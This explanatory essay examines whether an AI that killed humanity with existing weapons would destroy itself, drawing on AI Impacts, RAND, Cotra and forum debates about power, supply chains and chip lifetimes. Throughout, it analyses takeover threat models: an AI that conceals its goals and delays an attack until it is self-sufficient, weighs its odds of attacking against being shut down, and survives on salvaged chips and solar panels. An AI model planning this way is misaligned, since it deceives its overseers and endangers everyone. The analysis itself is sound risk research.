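# Would an AI that killed humanity with existing weapons destroy itself?

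## What AI systems need from human industry

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on chips in large buildings that draw power from the electric grid and need replacement parts from factories on several continents. People operate nearly all of this infrastructure. According to the self-defeat argument, an AI still dependent on human industry would destroy itself by killing humanity, because its machines would not long outlast the people who maintain them.

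The argument is a response to researchers' worry that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, might seek control almost regardless of its final goal. They call this tendency instrumental convergence. Extra resources help with most long-term goals, and people who object to the system's goals could switch it off.

An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity, does not require killing anyone. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes takeover from human extinction in an essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while people still did key physical jobs for them. The self-defeat argument is about an AI that kills everyone, so it has little force against this kind of takeover.

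The AI's survival also depends on what it uses to kill people. Existing means are weapons and methods that people already know, as opposed to technology still to be invented. Some well-known takeover stories rely on uninvented technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned of extinction from AI, once described an attack with "tiny diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that nobody today can build. An AI with such advanced technology might also be able to build itself new hardware from common materials and so do without power plants and chip factories. An AI limited to existing means would have to keep running on the hardware we have now.

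### The production chain, from the running model to the mine

Specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), run an AI model by performing arithmetic on the very large set of numbers that makes it up. Big models run across many chips. Engineers restart jobs that crash, patch security holes and move work off faulty machines, and without them problems would begin within hours or days. This is the human work that AI systems are closest to doing themselves. An AI able to attack humanity could presumably maintain its own software, but the rest of the supply chain requires physical work.

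AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years, so if the supply of new ones stopped, the machines already running would take years to fail. In the meantime, technicians would have to find and replace the units that fail early.

The data center around the chips needs more upkeep than the chips themselves. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, which pumps, fans and chillers have to remove. If cooling fails completely, servers overheat or shut themselves down within minutes. Staff replace failed power supplies and leaking pumps, clean filters, treat the cooling water and reorder spare parts. Operators install more equipment than they need, so the first few breakdowns do little harm. Without staff, a data center might run for days or weeks before faults began to add up, and would then lose capacity over months.

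That estimate assumes the power stays on, but the power supply would probably be the first thing to fail without people. Grid controllers match generation to demand around the clock. Plant crews watch boilers, turbines and reactors, other workers deliver coal, and line crews put wires back up after storms. Without these workers, parts of the grid might fail within hours and most of it within days or weeks, depending on the fuel and the region. Data centers keep diesel generators for blackouts, but these run for only a day or a few days before someone has to refill the tanks.

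If chip plants, or fabs, stopped working, a running AI would not be affected until its own chips began to fail years later, unless it was trying to grow, in which case it would be affected at once. A fab builds up circuits on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, through hundreds of steps that take months. The journalist Timothy B. Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine work and that people remain for when a machine needs fixing. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, he describes thousands of people in Taiwan who know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people pass on through practice but have not written down. Without its staff, a fab would stop turning out good chips within hours or days.

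Fabs in turn depend on the firms that build their machines and mix their chemicals. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto wafers, and its field engineers help maintain them. Other suppliers purify gases and make the light-sensitive coatings for wafers. According to AI Impacts, each step of the supply chain has only a few key companies, and the steps are scattered across the world. A fab would need fresh chemicals within weeks, and spare parts and service visits within weeks or months.

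AI systems also depend on mines, and on the ships, trucks and ports that connect the rest of the supply chain. Cotra's account of chipmaking in Planned Obsolescence begins at the specialized mines that yield quartz pure enough for semiconductors. How quickly a lost shipment would affect AI systems depends on the cargo. A coal plant without deliveries would use up its stockpile in weeks, whereas a quartz shortage would affect wafer makers and then fabs before any data center went without chips. Lee adds less visible jobs, such as climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable or crawling through tight spaces to connect it. The work is also spread across many places, so if a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

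It is unclear where the chain stops. Clara Collier, who moderated the *Asterisk* conversation, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. The trucks need tires, for example, and the tire factory needs its own machines. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and count how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AIs. Without such a map, she guesses that the present AI population needs tens of millions of people. She and Lee agreed on that figure in passing, but it is an order-of-magnitude guess. Lee could not say whether the human workforce in a more automated future would number in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

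### What it would mean for AI to be self-sufficient

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a completely self-sufficient AI population as a milestone to forecast. Such a population includes AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that produces and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves even if every human suddenly died, either indefinitely or at least until they reached hard physical limits.

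Cotra offered this partly because she was impatient with the older term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Commentators had been arguing over whether Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, already counted as AGI, and she thought the term was too vague to settle anything. A scenario in which a plague leaves only machines is easier to picture. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had suggested a similar working definition of AGI the year before.

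Unlike his test, Cotra's requires more than ability. Suppose an AI could do every job in the production chain if it had the robots, but people still build and maintain the power plants. If those people died, the AI might be unable to make and deploy robots fast enough to save the grid it runs on, though Cotra allows that it might find some creative way out. Whether an AI is self-sufficient therefore depends on how far its owners have already deployed it as well as on its intelligence. She considers this a merit of the definition because she expects AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to race to automate as soon as the AIs are good enough, with regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks adding no more than a couple of years. One can accept the definition without that forecast, which Lee doesn't share. He once wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, but they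 still weren't six years later.

The definition also requires more than survival. According to Planned Obsolescence, the AIs would need robots to avoid powering down. The robots would maintain the power supply and the buildings, repair what breaks and eventually replace it. The AIs would also have to make more copies of themselves. At first they could do this with software alone, by distilling themselves into smaller models or making their code more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, further growth would require quartz, wafers, lithography, new buildings and new power sources. To grow on a very large scale, the AIs would have to find new materials as old ones ran short, cope with the heat and pollution of their own industry, and protect themselves against geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the sun and can knock out power grids. Cotra thinks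 solving these problems would take science well beyond what humans have.

The self-defeat argument concerns the lower of the two requirements, which is that the AI keep running. An AI that kept a few thousand chips running for decades after humanity was gone would not have destroyed itself, even if it could not yet make new ones. But once those chips wore out, it would need some way of making computers to keep running, and that would require fabs and mines.

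It may be hard to tell when AI no longer needs people. Cotra expects a period when AIs do most of the research, many robots are at work, and people still handle some tasks, but nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. She also suggests weaker milestones that may matter sooner, such as an AI population that a thousand unskilled workers could sustain while wearing head cameras and taking directions from an AI through earpieces.

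### How the argument developed

The self-defeat argument is a response to a scenario in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay Yudkowsky published in 2022. He wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as a world in which everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". He was describing how badly people would lose, and did not address in that sentence what the AI would need to keep running afterward.

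*A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post about transformative AI (TAI) that AI Impacts (2023) lists among its work from April to June of that year, argues that an AI which killed everyone, starting from something like present society, would destroy itself. Commenters soon objected that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would be competent enough to have secured its independence first. One of them was more worried about a weaker system that does enormous damage without thinking ahead and later needs maintenance that no one is left to provide.

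Around the same time, the futurist Alexey Turchin reached a related conclusion in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He wrote that an AI without an independent robot industry could kill everybody and itself, or rule by enslaving people, but could not rule a world without humans. Turchin thought advanced nanotechnology was the best candidate for such an industry, but not the only one. He also described a slower route, in which an AI first gains power in a single country and builds its robots there.

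Forum debates in 2024 and 2025 went into more practical detail. Much of the disagreement was about whether an AI could rely on salvaged equipment instead of making its own. Some participants expected the grid to collapse within days, shutting down the AI. Others imagined a small AI running on solar panels and using a couple of remote-controlled robots to collect chips from abandoned houses, with no time limit on rebuilding industry. At least one exchange ended in partial agreement after it became clear that one side had assumed a grid and the other had not.

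In another scenario, industry is automated before humanity dies out. Andrew Critch's *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) gave about a 35 percent chance of extinction from the initial development of AGI, and a further 50 percent chance that humanity would afterward slowly cede control of the Earth and die out. In the slower case, industries able to sustain a non-human economy would most likely automate gradually, and the last people would die through pollution, resource depletion or war. The self-defeat argument does not apply to that sequence, because the machines would no longer need people by the time humanity died out.

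When Cotra proposed her milestone in January 2026, she took as a premise the core of the argument, that AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. She and Lee disagree about how long that will remain true. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while his median estimate is fifty years.

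## The argument that killing everyone would be suicide for the AI

The self-defeat argument is that an AI won't kill everyone because doing so would also kill the AI. This combines claims about industry with claims about what an AI wants and believes, and the two kinds of claims need separate evidence. Written out in full, the argument has six premises.

1. The AI needs the production chain to keep running.
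2. People operate the production chain.
3. Killing those people with existing means would stop it.
4. The AI could not replace them before its power or hardware failed.
5. The AI's goals require it to survive.
6. The AI knows all of this.

Hardly anyone disputes that today's AI systems depend on a production chain run by people. Even commenters who reject the argument tend to accept that current systems would not outlive their operators. Most of the disagreement is about whether a future AI could replace the people who run the chain in time.

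In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and rarely disagreed about present facts. For 76 percent of the 1,943 conclusions in the sample, the models had to supply at least one premise that the guests had left unstated. The one-sentence version of the self-defeat argument also omits premises about the AI's goals and what the AI knows.

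### What follows from the premises

The first four premises, which are about machines and labor, together imply only that the AI would stop running some time after it killed everyone. If its goals also require it to survive, the attack would defeat those goals, but it would still have killed everyone.

Predicting the AI's behavior also requires the last premise. If the AI understands its dependence and acts on that understanding, it will not attack yet. People's safety therefore depends on the AI's belief about its own prospects, which could be wrong. An AI that could run the world's factories but doubted it would hold back, while one that wrongly thought it could run them might attack, and then both sides would lose.

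The six premises do not show that humanity is safe, though some people conclude that it is. One forum writer described AIs and humans as symbiotic, and wrote that only a suicidal AI would try to exterminate people and that most other AIs would fight it. But the premises describe the situation at one moment, and the AI cannot replace its workers only until someone builds the replacements.

### The AI Impacts post and the gamble on untested skills

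Jeffrey Heninger made the argument most fully in a May 2023 AI Impacts post on transformative AI. He started from the point that making the other side lose is not the same as winning, because both sides can lose. He then considered several objections, the most important being that an AI smart enough to be dangerous might work out how to run the production chain on its own.

Heninger accepted that the AI might, but he thought it could not be confident of this without trying. Much of what it would need is tacit knowledge, which even other human organizations have struggled to copy. An AI that killed the engineers who have this knowledge would be risking its survival on skills it had never used. Better robots would reduce the risk but not remove it because, as Heninger pointed out, most people have fully capable hands and still find particular skills hard to learn.

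Small chances of failure add up. Suppose that keeping the chain going takes 100 separate skills, that the AI has a 99 percent chance of getting each one right, and that a single failure is fatal. If the chances are independent, it gets all of them right with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so an AI that was nearly sure of every individual skill would still probably die. If it can try each skill twice before time runs out, the chance of failing at any one skill falls to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of getting through all 100 rises to about 99 percent. These numbers are invented, and second tries would not be independent of the first, since an AI that misunderstood a process once might well misunderstand it again. Even so, the risk depends on how long the leftover power and chips would last, because that determines how many mistakes the AI could make and still recover.

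Whether an attack makes sense also depends on what the AI expects to happen if it waits. Let p be its chance of surviving without people if it attacks now, and q its chance of getting what it wants if it holds off. If success is worth the same either way and failure is worth nothing, the AI should attack only when p is greater than q. An AI that expects people to go on trusting it and building robots for it has a high q, so it might not attack even with a 90 percent chance of surviving. An AI that expects its developers to shut it down next week has a q close to zero, so it may see an attack as worthwhile even if its chance of surviving is low. Heninger described an attack without a guarantee of self-sufficiency as "unacceptably risking the future", which is right for an AI that has good prospects if it waits.

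Early in the post he wrote that murdering all humans "is suicide for the TAI". By the end he claimed only that an AI that does so without first securing its supply chain "takes a risk of destroying itself", which he called potential murder-suicide. This weaker claim is easier to defend because it holds even if the AI would have managed to replace its workers, as long as it could not be sure of that beforehand.

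An AI could try to remove the uncertainty by practicing first. Heninger answered that people would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid much more easily than they could tell whether it was deceiving them about its goals. That assumes the practice would look suspicious. If companies were already using AI systems to run factories and power plants, the AIs would get much of this practice from their assigned work.

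Heninger also considered whether the AI might enslave or persuade the skilled workers, but he thought this would be hard with so many people in so many places. He conceded that an AI might not care about dooming itself, and that his argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. He added that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to gather resources and power, and so less reason to kill everyone.

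### Would an AI able to kill everyone already be independent?

Some commenters thought Heninger had misjudged the kind of AI in question, because an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already be independent of humans. This is a reasonable reading of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the AI is far more capable than people and would probably have planned for its electricity supply. But Heninger specified an attack that starts from something like our current society, in which no AI has its own power plants, so the commenters are assuming a different starting point.

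The reply can also be an inference that an AI able to kill everyone could run industry too. This begs the question, because Heninger argues that the first ability does not bring the second with it. The two tasks are very different. A released pathogen spreads on its own, uses its victims' bodies to reproduce, and only has to succeed once, while a chip fab has to get hundreds of steps right day after day in a building that somebody keeps clean, powered and supplied. AI systems are also uneven in what they can do, so one could be brilliant at biology and still have no way to replace a pump. One of the commenters who made this reply acknowledged that AIs so far have been superhuman in narrow areas while failing in ways that people would not.

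A better version of the reply appeals to foresight instead of industrial skill. Killing everyone at once would take careful planning, and an AI that could plan so well would presumably notice that it needed people to keep its power running. It would then build its own industry first, or wait. This version does not beg the question, but it isn't really an objection to the self-defeat argument. It supports the premise that the AI knows it depends on people, and it leads to the same prediction, that a competent AI would not attack yet. The remaining dispute is whether the delay should reassure anyone.

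The appeal to foresight also doesn't cover an AI that has little of it. The commenter who worried about a weaker system doing enormous damage without thinking ahead compared the result to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. Such a system would have to be capable enough to cause a catastrophe but too limited to see that the catastrophe would destroy it too. Nobody knows how wide that range of abilities is, but AI development could pass through it before reaching the highly capable planner that Yudkowsky had in mind.

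### Looking for solutions from the AI's side

Another commenter on the AI Impacts post agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days and was interested in how many, but complained that Heninger had not tried to answer that question. The commenter said Heninger had made "no effort whatsoever" to imagine being an AI that faced these problems and wanted to solve them, so he had missed obvious partial fixes and overstated the difficulties.

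This point has some merit. Heninger considered the AI's options separately and found each inadequate or risky, but an AI could combine several of them. Before attacking, it might stockpile spare parts. Afterward, it might switch off most of its chips to save power and keep them as replacements for the rest. It might also design computers that were slower than today's but much easier to make. Heninger's standard was that the AI should be confident it could recreate "its entire supply chain". An AI that could keep a small part of itself running for long enough would not have to meet that standard on the first day, because it could learn the remaining skills over time.

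However, it is much easier to think of fixes than to know that they would work. A store of spare chips is useless without something to install them, and a robot that can do that will need spare parts too. The commenter did not check any particular plan for such problems. Several of the fixes also require preparation while people are still alive, so the AI would have to delay the attack, much as Heninger would predict.

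The complaint does show that listing the jobs people do today does not prove that an AI would fail without people. One would also have to estimate the minimum an AI would need to keep running, how long its supplies would last, and how much it could rebuild in the meantime.

### RAND's requirements for extinction

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank known for its Cold War work on preventing nuclear catastrophe, arrived at a similar requirement from a different question. They wanted to know whether an AI could cause human extinction at all, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who worked on the study with an engineer and a mathematician, described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

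- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to "carry on without humans around to support it"

The study is a RAND report from May 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) gives the report's version of the last requirement as the ability "to survive and operate without human maintainers". Both wordings set a lower bar than Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI, because the AI only has to keep going until it has finished killing everyone. It doesn't have to make new copies of itself or last indefinitely.

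RAND included the requirement because existing means would probably not kill everyone at once. According to Vermeer, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed with nearly 100 percent lethality, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to hunt them down after society had begun to collapse. By that stage, according to a RAND passage quoted in The Sociable, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down."

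Unlike Heninger's argument, the RAND team's doesn't require the AI to care about its own future, because even an AI that didn't care what happened to it after the last person died would have to keep running until then. The RAND team's argument also leads to a different outcome, in which the AI stops working while some people are still alive.

Cotra roughly guessed that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, so the 800,000 survivors scattered around the world could not come close to keeping the production chain going, even if they wanted to. An attack could therefore fall well short of extinction and still destroy the AI that carried it out.

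The requirement that the AI survive without human maintainers fits a pandemic better than it fits the climate scenario that RAND also examined. In that scenario, an AI secretly arranges the production of a few hundred megatons of gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. The gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so once enough of them were there, the heating would continue even if the AI stopped running. The Sociable lists three minimum capabilities for this scenario: large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment, and the objective of extinction. That list omits survival without maintainers, which is on the general list. An AI willing to die might do all of its work while people still ran the factories and the grid, although it would have to hide an enormous industrial project from them. RAND's four requirements are the judgment of a small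 team that reasoned through three scenarios, and the climate scenario suggests that the need to outlast humanity may have exceptions.

### Why people are not safe just because an AI would wait

If the argument is correct, a competent AI would not attack while it depended on people. But people would remain safe only if the AI never stopped depending on them, or did not want to kill them once it stopped.

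Dependence on human workers may for a while outweigh an AI's motives for killing people, but those motives would remain when the dependence ended. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a forum post, gives two such motives. An AI that can use more resources has a reason to harvest the living world as well as the sun's energy. And people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first.

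The AI could also work to end its dependence on humans sooner. One commenter compared this to Uber, which needed human drivers to make money but still tried to develop driverless cars. According to the essay on symbiosis, other AIs would stop an attacker, but the same commenter pointed out that self-preservation would give them a reason to step in only while killing humanity would destroy them too.

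In its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory argued that an AI that had taken control would not need to hurry. People would probably never regain control, so the AI would have billions of years to carry out any plan. On this view, it would not have to meet all of RAND's requirements on the day it took over. It could keep people alive until it learned to do without them.

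Even an AI that always needed people might leave them badly off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term future, possibly while living in material comfort. They note that avoiding one of these outcomes does not mean avoiding the others. An AI that relied on human industry would have good reason to prevent extinction, and probably collapse as well, since collapse would stop the power plants and fabs. That reliance would not give it a reason to leave people in charge. If anything, the AI would want more control over the workers it needed, whether by paying, persuading or forcing them.

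The symbiosis essay claims that AIs' dependence on people keeps people safe, but its author eventually gave up much of that claim after other forum members questioned it. The author agreed that AIs would one day no longer need humans, and hoped that their empathy and compassion would have grown along with their intelligence. That hope may be justified, but it concerns the AIs' values rather than their need for people to run the power plants.

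## How long power and computers would last without people

The fourth premise of the self-defeat argument is that an AI could not replace the people who run its machines before its power or hardware failed. Power would almost certainly fail before the chips did, but how soon each kind of power plant would stop depends largely on how it gets its fuel.

| Power source | What would probably fail first | Rough time without staff |
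|---|---|---|
| Gas | Pipeline pressure, or a fault that trips the plant and that nobody resets | Hours to days |
| Coal | The coal feed to the boiler | Hours to a day or two |
| Nuclear | Automatic shutdown when the grid becomes unstable | Hours to days, perhaps weeks on a steady grid |
| Hydro | The grid connection, and later clogged intakes or worn bearings | Weeks to months if it still has a steady load |
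| Solar on the grid | Inverters, which switch off when the grid goes dead | Seconds after the local grid fails |
| Off-grid solar with batteries | Batteries, then inverters | Several years for batteries, decades for panels |

These times are rough estimates, because no power company has tested how long its plants would run without any staff. They also assume nobody prepared the plants beforehand.

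A coal plant would not run long without people, even though the pile in its yard may hold enough fuel for weeks or months. The bunkers that feed the boiler hold only hours' worth, and someone has to drive the bulldozers that push more coal onto the conveyor. A gas plant stores almost no fuel and relies on wells, processing plants and compressor stations run by their own crews.

A nuclear reactor looks more promising because it runs for 18 months to two years between refuelings. But its safety systems shut it down when they detect something abnormal, such as the loss of the lines that carry its power away. The fuel stays hot long after shutdown, so the cooling pumps need electricity from outside or from diesel generators, which typically have about a week's fuel at American plants. An abandoned reactor would therefore soon consume power instead of supplying it, and could eventually melt down.

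Hydroelectric dams would last longest of the large plants, because water reaches them without human help and operators already run many of them remotely. Some smaller sources might last longer. Summiz's *If all humans died, when would the last light go out?*, a summary of an essay from the webcomic xkcd, gives off-grid geothermal plants a few years before corrosion stops them, and diesel generators in remote areas days to months. It is a popular treatment and its figures are no firmer than those in the table, but in it, too, most lights go out early because the grid fails.

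### Why a grid can collapse while single sites keep running

On an alternating-current grid, the large generators all turn in step, and their speed stays steady only while supply matches demand from second to second. When a big coal plant runs out of fuel, the other generators slow down slightly. Reserve plants can make up the difference at first, but if too many plants drop out, the remaining generators slow so much that automatic relays disconnect some of them to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. Automatic systems also cut off blocks of customers to stop this cascade, so the grid would probably survive its first few losses, but it would not last long as more plants stopped and nobody restarted them.

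A dam that supplies only one data center can keep running after other power plants fail, because it only has to match its output to that data center's demand. Engineers call this islanding. The site needs controls that can hold the frequency steady without the grid, and it must either disconnect from the failing grid in time or restart afterward. Some hydro plants can start without outside power, but most large coal and nuclear plants can't.

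People debating an AI's survival often confuse the two. In 2024 Nikola Jurkovic wrote on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, that killing all humans would be suicide for a misaligned AI because the electricity would fail soon after. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that solar panels would keep working indefinitely and that nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run by themselves for weeks or months, and asked what Jurkovic meant by "soon". Jurkovic answered that he had been thinking of days or weeks, but that months also seemed plausible.

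Gwern's estimate is probably too generous for a reactor on a collapsing grid, though it is reasonable for a dam with a steady load. He also listed radioisotope generators, which make electricity from the heat of decaying material such as plutonium. They last for decades, but the largest ones on spacecraft have supplied only about 300 watts, less than half of what one high-end AI chip draws.

Gwern also argued that the AI could take over the many poorly secured computers embedded in industrial equipment and use them to run much of the grid, or at least to shut it down in an orderly way. It could also store energy in advance. Another LessWrong commenter, jimrandomh, argued that power plants could go without refueling, possibly for a long while, if only the data centers were drawing power.

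Shutting off other loads would help some plants far more than others. A dam can send less water through its turbines and save the rest. A coal plant usually can't run steadily below about a third or half of its full output, so a pile that would last two months at full output might last four to six, if something moved the coal. The AI could also lose remote control of a substation within hours or days of a power failure, when the batteries for its switches and radios ran out. After that, someone would have to go there. The AI might therefore use its first hours to abandon most of the grid and save a few sites.

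An AI might need only a few working sites to survive. Gwern said it needed only one to rebuild from, and he wondered why an AI in Amazon's data center next to a nuclear plant would care about the rest of the American grid. That AI probably would need the grid, since a reactor normally shuts down when it loses its grid connection. A data center next to a dam would be a better example.

### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

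An AI that needed very little power could also do without dams. *Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) returned to an old worry that a small team might build a system that went from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. In the comments, a critic wrote that much of the fear of such a system depends on assuming it could do without long supply lines. The critic granted that some technology could remove the need for most logistics, but expected developing it to take at least a year of real-world experiments.

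Byrnes disagreed, even assuming that no exotic nanotechnology exists. He thought a superintelligent AI could get money and break into most computer systems within days or weeks, and then pay, persuade, threaten or trick people into building and releasing new pandemics. If the grid went down as a result, the AI could rebuild from one chip connected to a solar cell and one remotely operated robot, as long as the robot could build more robots and collect more chips and panels. He added that the AI would realistically have many such setups in different places.

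The critic answered that the chips and robots depended on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. The critic thought an AI that hadn't automated the economy first would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots, because it would have very little computing power and fewer easily reached resources.

Byrnes then asked the critic to imagine, for simplicity, that everyone on Earth dies at the same moment. An AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann is left running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. Each time the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. Byrnes asked what exactly would break within weeks or months. Solar cells can work for 30 years, he wrote, and people have reported GPUs lasting for decades. He argued that an AI that could not get new chips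 would take very good care of the old ones, keeping them free of dust and much cooler than their makers require, and that if one robot broke, the other could repair it.

The critic replied that the generators would fail, the AI would have no power within two weeks at most, and the grid would realistically collapse within days. Byrnes pointed out that he had put solar panels in the story so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. He admitted that this was not trivial, because home solar systems where he lives shut down when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries, wire and the electronics already attached to the panels. The critic, who had not realized that the AI was off the grid, agreed that in that case it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

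The critic conceded much but did not retract the estimate of centuries. Byrnes himself expected it to be a long while before the AI could run a semiconductor industry. He thought this did not matter because the AI would have "all the time in the world", which is true only if its existing hardware lasts until then.

"A chip and a solar panel" also understates the equipment needed. A high-end data-center GPU with its share of a server uses about a kilowatt. A 400-watt rooftop panel averages perhaps 70 watts over the year, including nights, so running one such chip continuously takes about 14 panels. Getting through a 14-hour winter night takes 14 kilowatt-hours of storage, which is dozens of ordinary car batteries or about a quarter of a typical electric car's pack. A well-equipped suburban house could therefore power one chip, though less reliably in a cloudy winter. For 1,000 chips, the AI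 would need around 14,000 panels, or a small solar farm, and more than 200 electric-car packs. All of this equipment exists in large quantities, so the limit is how fast the robots can collect and connect it.

### How long the leftover chips would last

AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts five to seven years, while Byrnes wrote of decades. In the 2024 thread, Gwern wrote that half of working semiconductors would take "multiple decades" to fail, particularly if nobody was using them. Gwern expected billions of processors to be usable a century from now, some after mild repair.

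Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a chip's lifetime. Companies replace GPUs when newer ones do more work for the same electricity, and a chip that is no longer worth its power bill may still work. An AI with no other source of chips would keep using it. Failure records from busy data centers would not settle how long chips can last either, since the machines run hot around the clock and technicians often replace a whole unit when one small part has failed.

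Annual failure rates make the lifetimes easier to compare. If 9 percent of the remaining chips fail each year, half are left after about seven years, which matches the top of the AI Impacts range if that range is read as a half-life. If 3 percent fail each year, half are left after about 23 years, which is at the low end of what Gwern had in mind. Neither rate was measured. For illustration, suppose the AI starts with 10 million chips.

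| Years after the attack | Chips left at 9% failures a year | Chips left at 3% failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 million | 7.4 million |
| 25 | 950,000 | 4.7 million |
| 50 | 90,000 | 2.2 million |
| 100 | 800 | 480,000 |

The number of chips at the start matters less than one might expect. Ten times as many would give the AI another 24 years at the higher failure rate and 76 years at the lower one, so it matters less that the debaters' figures for the stock are loose. Gwern's figure of billions includes ordinary processors as well as GPUs. Byrnes thought there were hundreds of millions of decent GPUs in big data centers. The real number must be much lower, because 200 million high-end GPUs at a kilowatt each would use around two-fifths as much electricity as the United States.

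If 3 percent of the chips failed each year, about 1,000 of the 10 million would be left after 300 years, the low end of the critic's estimate for how long it would take to make robots. If 9 percent failed each year, there would almost certainly be none. Byrnes's patient AI therefore needs the lower failure rate, a faster rebuilding program than the critic expects, or some way to slow the losses.

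An AI could slow chip failures by keeping most of its chips switched off. Suppose it has 10,000 chips but needs only 1,000 at a time, and that 9 percent of running chips and 1 percent of stored chips fail each year. If it runs all of them, it is down to 1,000 after about 24 years. If it runs 1,000 and stores the rest, it takes about 90 a year out of storage as replacements, and the store lasts about 69 years. Storing chips gives it less computing in total, about 69,000 chip-years over those 69 years, compared with about 95,000 over 24 years if it runs them all. An AI with a hard design problem might prefer to run everything at once, while one waiting for its robots to finish slow physical work would do better to save its chips.

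These calculations assume that chips fail at a constant rate, but electronics tend to fail more often when they are new and again when they wear out, so the estimates for a century from now could be far too high. Running chips cool slows many kinds of damage, but repeatedly heating and cooling a circuit board strains its solder joints. An AI that computed only in daylight so that it needed fewer batteries would strain them every day.

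A GPU also needs a working computer around it. Power supplies, fans and some capacitors often wear out before the processor does. Flash drives slowly lose their data if left without power for years, and the AI itself might be stored on one. Robots could salvage spares for all of these parts, but the spares would eventually run out. Abandoned buildings leak, flood and burn, so chips in sealed warehouse boxes would probably last longer than chips in a rack under a broken roof. Gwern estimated that at least several million new chips would be in warehouses or in transit.

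### Needing fewer chips

Another participant in the 2024 thread thought the AI could get by on less and less hardware. This commenter suggested estimating how fast AI software would be improving when an AI became able to kill everyone, and then how many months the existing computers would have to last before the AI could build robots or more advanced machinery. The commenter guessed that progress would be fastest around then, so a few more doublings in efficiency might be enough, and that these would take only weeks or months.

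Slower efficiency gains than these would be enough to offset failing chips. If half the chips fail every seven years, an AI that doubles its efficiency every seven years can keep doing the same amount of work. At the lower failure rate, it would need to double its efficiency only every 23 years. After three doublings, it could do its original work on an eighth of the chips.

The timing is more of a problem. The fast software progress the commenter expects would presumably come from huge numbers of AI copies running experiments in data centers, most of which would lose power within days of the attack. An AI that needed a few more doublings after that would have to achieve them with whatever computers it still had running. It would be safer to make the improvements first and attack later, but the AI would need people to keep the power on until then.

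Better software can't produce hardware, and one reply in the thread argued that the AI would need enough robots to maintain the chip plants and their suppliers, not just "some robots", or else another way to make high-performance computers. The commenter answered that software gains would probably let the AI put off making many more chips until it had technology advanced enough to make that easy, but said someone should think this through carefully.

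### What the salvage case takes for granted

Salvage is a good answer to the claim that an AI would lose its power within weeks, if the AI is small enough. Byrnes assumes a system that needs about one chip to do the thinking of one person, including learning as it goes. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests a similar assumption for estimating how long AI would take to develop a given technology. Its example is an AI that can replace a remote worker while running on a single H100, an Nvidia data-center GPU. The example is part of a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence that such a system will exist.

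Today's largest models need several such GPUs with very fast connections between them. The critic argued that, for this reason, nobody outside the AI companies currently has the equipment to run a superintelligent AI. Byrnes answered that he expected future systems to be much more efficient, and that running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Most of the gaming GPUs that he imagines robots collecting from houses have only a fraction of an H100's memory. If the AI didn't fit on them, it would have to rely on the smaller, more distant supply in data centers and server rooms.

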